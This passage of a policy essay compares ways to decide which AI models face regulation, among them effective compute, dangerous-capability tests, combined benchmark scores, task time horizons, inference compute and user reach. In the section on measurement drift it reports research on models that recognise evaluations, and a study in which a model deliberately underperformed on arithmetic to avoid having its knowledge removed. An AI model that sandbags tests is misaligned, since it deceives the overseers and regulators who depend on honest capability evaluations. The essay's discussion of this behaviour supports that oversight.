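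K = 90^(log₂(1/0.8)) ≈ 4.3

whatever mix of extra compute and better methods produced the improvement.

Under version 2.2, a fourfold increase on tests in risky areas triggered a full round of safety testing. OpenAI's first safety framework (2023) set the trigger at twofold, and Google DeepMind's (2024) set it at sixfold. A developer can track the measure during pre-training, well before release.

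But K depends on the tasks and on the scale of training, because some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute in larger runs. Anthropic also had no way to express post-training gains in the same unit, so it measured them by time instead and required new tests after six months of such improvements. Outsiders could not calculate K from hardware records alone, because they would also need the baseline model and the test results. Each company used its own baseline, so a legal threshold would need a common one.

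Anthropic has since dropped the trigger. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, mentions the fourfold figure only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Most leading developers now set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and test whether their models have reached them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds such thresholds in most of them. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical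 or biological weapons.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy sets out how to test for this. The company first had to identify the most likely routes to harm, then design tests of the skills each route requires. Because an attacker might steal a model or get around its safeguards, testers used versions without safety training and gave them the tools and fine-tuning that an attacker could realistically obtain. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of tests. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it.

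Capability tests measure the harm that regulators worry about more directly than any other measure, but they need a trained model, so the results come late. Developers can compensate by testing partly trained versions or leaving a safety margin. Google DeepMind (2025) uses early-warning evaluations and applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

A threshold written in words is also hard to turn into a test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is crossed if models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed it by as much. It also admitted that the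 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) also sets thresholds by capability, and an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Companies can also change what they commit to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a pause by one company could leave the least careful developers in the lead.

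### Combining benchmarks into one score

General benchmarks are cheaper to run than tests for weapons skills. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, benchmarks and indicators of capability should supplement the compute threshold. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a method for doing this.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, ran 33 models on four benchmarks. Two were MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The others were the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and HumanEval, which consists of short programming tasks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best spreads the models out. With each benchmark score as a fraction between 0 and 1, the result is

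score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

or 1.83 with unrounded weights. A regulator would choose a reference model and use its score as the threshold. The study uses GPT-4o, with a score of 0.99, as an illustration. The table compares the result with the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

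| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP? | Combined score | At or above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | unpublished | probably not | 3.11 | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | 1.83 | yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | no | 1.11 | yes |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | probably | 0.99 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | 0.52 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10^24 | no | −2.66 | no |

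The best of the 33 models is probably below the compute threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold and falls short of the reference score. A capability measure should correct this kind of error.

R1 shows how such a measure can fail. It was one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, but it scored lower than Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. A regulator should have been able to tell that the test had gone wrong, since R1 scored 7% on GPQA Diamond, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that wanted a low score could cause the same failure on purpose. The study presents the table as a proof of concept with many known faults.

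Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would hurt the developer's reputation, because customers look at the same benchmarks. They would also ban training on the test questions and prescribe how to run each test. If the regulator got a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result would count. This makes blatant underperformance risky if the regulator has the staff to repeat the tests.

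The choice of benchmarks has little effect on the ranking. Dropping any one of the four reverses the order of only about 4% of model pairs. The first component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, and its weights are so even that a simple average would rank the models almost the same way. The ranking is less stable for models near the threshold, which are the ones a regulator has to decide about. The researchers also suggest adding programming tasks that a model carries out as an agent, using only 50 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified to save money. If a model solved half of those 50, its score would have a standard error of about seven percentage points from chance alone.

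Epoch AI's Capabilities Index can combine many more benchmarks because each model need not take all of them. It fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where p is a model's expected score on a benchmark, c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks with difficulties of 0 and 2. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of 1, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73. A model that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 2, so it ranks higher despite its lower score. Epoch can estimate the two difficulties because other models have taken both tests. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

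The index can outlast any single benchmark because Epoch can link new tests to old ones, but it can only measure what the benchmarks have in common. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) found that the two models scored about the same on the index but 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own work. One research group's tasks are a narrow sample, but they show that models with similar index scores can differ in usefulness.

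### Task time horizons

METR's *time horizon* expresses capability as the length of task a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's first results, from March 2025, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which makes b about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would therefore complete about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

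A horizon is easier to interpret than an index number and has no maximum score. Anthropic used a similar idea in version 2.2 of its policy, which treated the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks as a sign that a model might be approaching the policy's thresholds for AI research.

The measure still loses precision when models can complete most of the tasks. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the best horizon would have been a little over three hours a year later. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that the model usually failed. Adding longer tasks means paying skilled people to spend days on each one.

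### How capability measures drift

A benchmark can lose its value within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize, one model scored 100% on a setup adapted for it and 70.3% on the standard one, so the result depended heavily on the setup. A legal threshold of 50% set in March would have covered no frontier model then, but this one by November on either setup.

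Reference models go out of date just as fast. Hobbhahn and colleagues based their example on GPT-4o as of February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, and dropping a benchmark when the three best models come within one percentage point of the highest possible score.

Models may also have seen the questions before. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original programmers' fixes from memory. It had also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two errors may not cancel out. Keeping the questions private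 reduces memorisation, but then developers can't test their own models in advance. SPEC faced a similar choice when it distributed its benchmarks as source code.

Language models, unlike processors, can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

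Some models have acted on such information. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research gave models arithmetic problems along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead developers to remove some of the model's knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The researchers designed the situation to provoke this, so the result is weak evidence of how often models underperform in ordinary tests. But the model clearly stayed below a threshold, much as carmakers designed cars to stay just inside a weight class, and its developer had not asked it to.

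Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

### Adding inference compute

A model can do better by using more compute on each answer, which training compute leaves out. One proposal is to combine the two on a logarithmic scale:

S = log₁₀(T) + w × log₁₀(k)

Here T is training compute, k is the compute used per answer relative to a standard short answer, and w is an exchange rate between the two. Logarithms are suitable because accuracy often rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) also derives this pattern from a theoretical model.

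Suppose DeepSeek-V3, with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, reasons for 20,000 tokens where a standard answer takes 500. Then k is 40. If w is 1, the extra reasoning is worth 40 times as much training:

S = 24.5 + 1.6 = 26.1

That corresponds to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold as well as the European one.

The result depends heavily on w. Andy Jones found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the inference compute in the game Hex. This makes w about 0.85 and lowers the total to about 8 × 10^25, below the American threshold. For language models, Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times more training can replace ten times the inference, which puts w between 1 and 2. If w is 2, the total is about 5 × 10^27. The value of w also varies with the task, since long reasoning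 helps with a mathematical proof but not with recalling an obscure date.

Users also decide how long a model reasons and how many attempts it makes, so a regulator would have to pick a standard budget for every model. A developer could then offer reasoning far beyond that budget as an option. The formula is a useful reminder that a model trained below a threshold may behave like one above it, but nobody has yet measured w well enough to put it in a statute.

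Another approach is to regulate inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict how people run models through commercial services. Companies already use the underlying technology for 15 of them, although it may not be reliable enough for enforcement. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

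A simple version would cap each customer's compute. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a daily cap of 10^20 operations would allow a customer about 1.4 billion tokens, or some 68,000 answers of 20,000 tokens each. A customer could evade the cap by spreading the work over many accounts, so the provider would have to verify customers' identities. Ansari adds that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring training runs does. None of the twenty mechanisms is rated adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and commercial services can't restrict a model that someone has downloaded. Heavy use is also weak evidence of harm, since a software company may need far more tokens than someone looking for help with a weapon.

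### The number of users

The AI Act already lets the Commission consider how widely people use a model. The criteria in Annex XIII include parameter count, the number of registered end-users and the model's impact on the EU market. The Commission presumes that this impact is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure a model's *reach*, the number of people who interact with it directly, excluding those who only read its output. Every month, each company that offers access to the model would report how many people sent it more than a minimum number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports for each model and might treat reach as relevant once it passed a few million people.

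Suppose a developer's chatbot has 3 million monthly users and 50,000 customers use the same model through its programming interface. One of those customers runs an app with 2 million users. The developer alone would report 3.05 million, because it sees the app as a single customer. When the app reports its own users, the total rises to 5.05 million. Some people use both services, so the true figure is lower, but Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to matter little.

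Outsiders can't replace these reports with public data. Downloads and search traffic don't show how many people use a model in a given month, and survey respondents rarely know which version they are using. Companies know how many people use each model, and most of them probably track the number already. Since the count applies to each model separately, a developer could lower it by spreading its customers over several versions, unless the regulator grouped those versions.

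Reach and capability track different harms. A slight political bias in a chatbot does little damage in one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use the same model, even if that model is far behind the frontier. Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than a weapon built with AI, but almost certain to be happening already. But a dangerous model may need only one user to cause a catastrophe. Reach is therefore a poor substitute for compute in a rule about catastrophic risk, though it might work better as a trigger for separate duties, such as testing for bias.

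### Compute as a trigger for testing

The table rates each measure on the same five questions, with training compute for comparison.

| Measure | When is it available? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a developer game it? | How long does it last? | What does it track? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | before training | partly, from hardware records | distil from a larger model | a few years at a fixed value | resources, and capability loosely |
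| Effective compute | during training | only with the developer's baseline | choose favourable tasks | longer than raw compute | capability on chosen tasks |
| Dangerous-capability tests | after some training | yes, with full access | test half-heartedly | definitions for years, tests for months | particular harms |
| Combined scores | after training | yes, by running the model | underperform, or train on the questions | about six months without updates | general capability |
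| Time horizon | after training | yes, at high cost | train on similar tasks | until models outgrow the tasks | mainly software ability |
| Training and inference compute combined | partly before release | partly | sell longer reasoning as an option | unknown | capability in use |
| Inference limits | during use | through providers' records | users can split accounts | shrinks as efficiency rises | amount of use |
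| Reach | after release | through providers' reports | split users among versions | years | widespread, milder harms |

Every measure that tracks capability closely needs at least a partly trained model, which is the argument for using two measures in sequence. Training compute determines which models developers have to test, and the test results determine the heavier duties. Heim and Koessler recommend this design, and Ansari also accepts training compute as a first screen. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy applied the same design within a company, with effective compute as the trigger for testing.

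Compute thresholds and capability tests are both unreliable, but adding tests can still improve on the threshold alone if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a compute threshold selects 100 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones. If the tests then identify 15 of those 18 and wrongly flag 8 of the 82 harmless models, the heavier duties apply to 23 models instead of 100. About 65% of those 23 models are dangerous, compared with 18% of the original 100.

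The drawback is that five dangerous models now escape, up from two. The tests missed three of them, and the other two were never tested because they used too little compute. A regulator can reduce the number that the tests miss by adopting Anthropic's earlier rule that an inconclusive result counts as a failure, but this would produce more false positives. Some duties also have to start before the results are known. Someone could steal a model while its developer is still testing it, so basic security has to begin when the model crosses the compute threshold.

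Better tests don't help with models that are never tested, so the design also needs a way to find models below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate such models under the AI Act, but officials first have to notice them. The cheapest part of Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal could help. They would start with MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, and set aside any model that scores below 65%. The rest would take GPQA Diamond and MATH, and only those that did well enough would go on to the expensive tests. Officials could apply the same steps to models below the compute threshold, starting with published scores. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76%, so it would have gone on to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 would have been set aside because of the 50% it got in the faulty run, so someone would still have to check implausible results.
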